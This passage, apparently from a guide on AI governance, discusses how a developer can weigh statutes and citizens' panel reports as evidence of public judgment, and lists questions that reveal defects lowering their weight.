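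Neither case settles the question for a bill on AI, where a legislator from the relevant committee may know far more than anyone else in the room and have a party position to defend. Politicians who volunteer to sit with citizens may also be unusually willing to listen. And readers of a joint recommendation can't tell who persuaded whom. The separate votes in Brussels help. If 40 of the 45 citizens back a rule in a secret ballot and the legislators reject it, the developer has two judgments to weigh, along with the legislators' reasons.

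### Questions to ask of either record

The developer can ask the following questions about a statute or a panel's report. Each defect found this way is a reason to give the judgment less weight on the point it affects.

| Question | Defect that lowers the weight |
| --- | --- |
| What exactly did they decide? | The developer's question is a different one, so she is guessing from a neighbouring case. |
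| Who informed them, and who chose those people? | One side supplied most of the evidence, or a sponsor set the question. |
| Did anyone check that they knew the facts the choice depends on? | There was no test, or it covered only what the briefing emphasised. |
| Would other accurate wording have changed the result? | Nobody tried a second version, and the vote was close. |
| How do they know what the public wants? | Legislators relied on letters and lobbyists, or the panel attracted only people keen on the subject. |
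| Did they give up one thing to get another? | A missing clause may be the price of a deal, so it is poor evidence of what anyone valued. |
| How did they handle conflicts between values? | They kept only principles that nobody minded, or left a vague phrase for someone else to define. |
| How many people decided, and by what margin? | A small panel split almost evenly, or a few votes in a committee decided the clause. |
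| Can the people affected remove or overrule them? | The rule will apply to people who had no say in choosing the legislators or the panel. |
| What happened to results the organiser or sponsor disliked? | Nobody promised in advance to publish them, or comments disappeared without a reply. |
| What has changed since? | The technology, the evidence or a court ruling has removed a reason they gave. |
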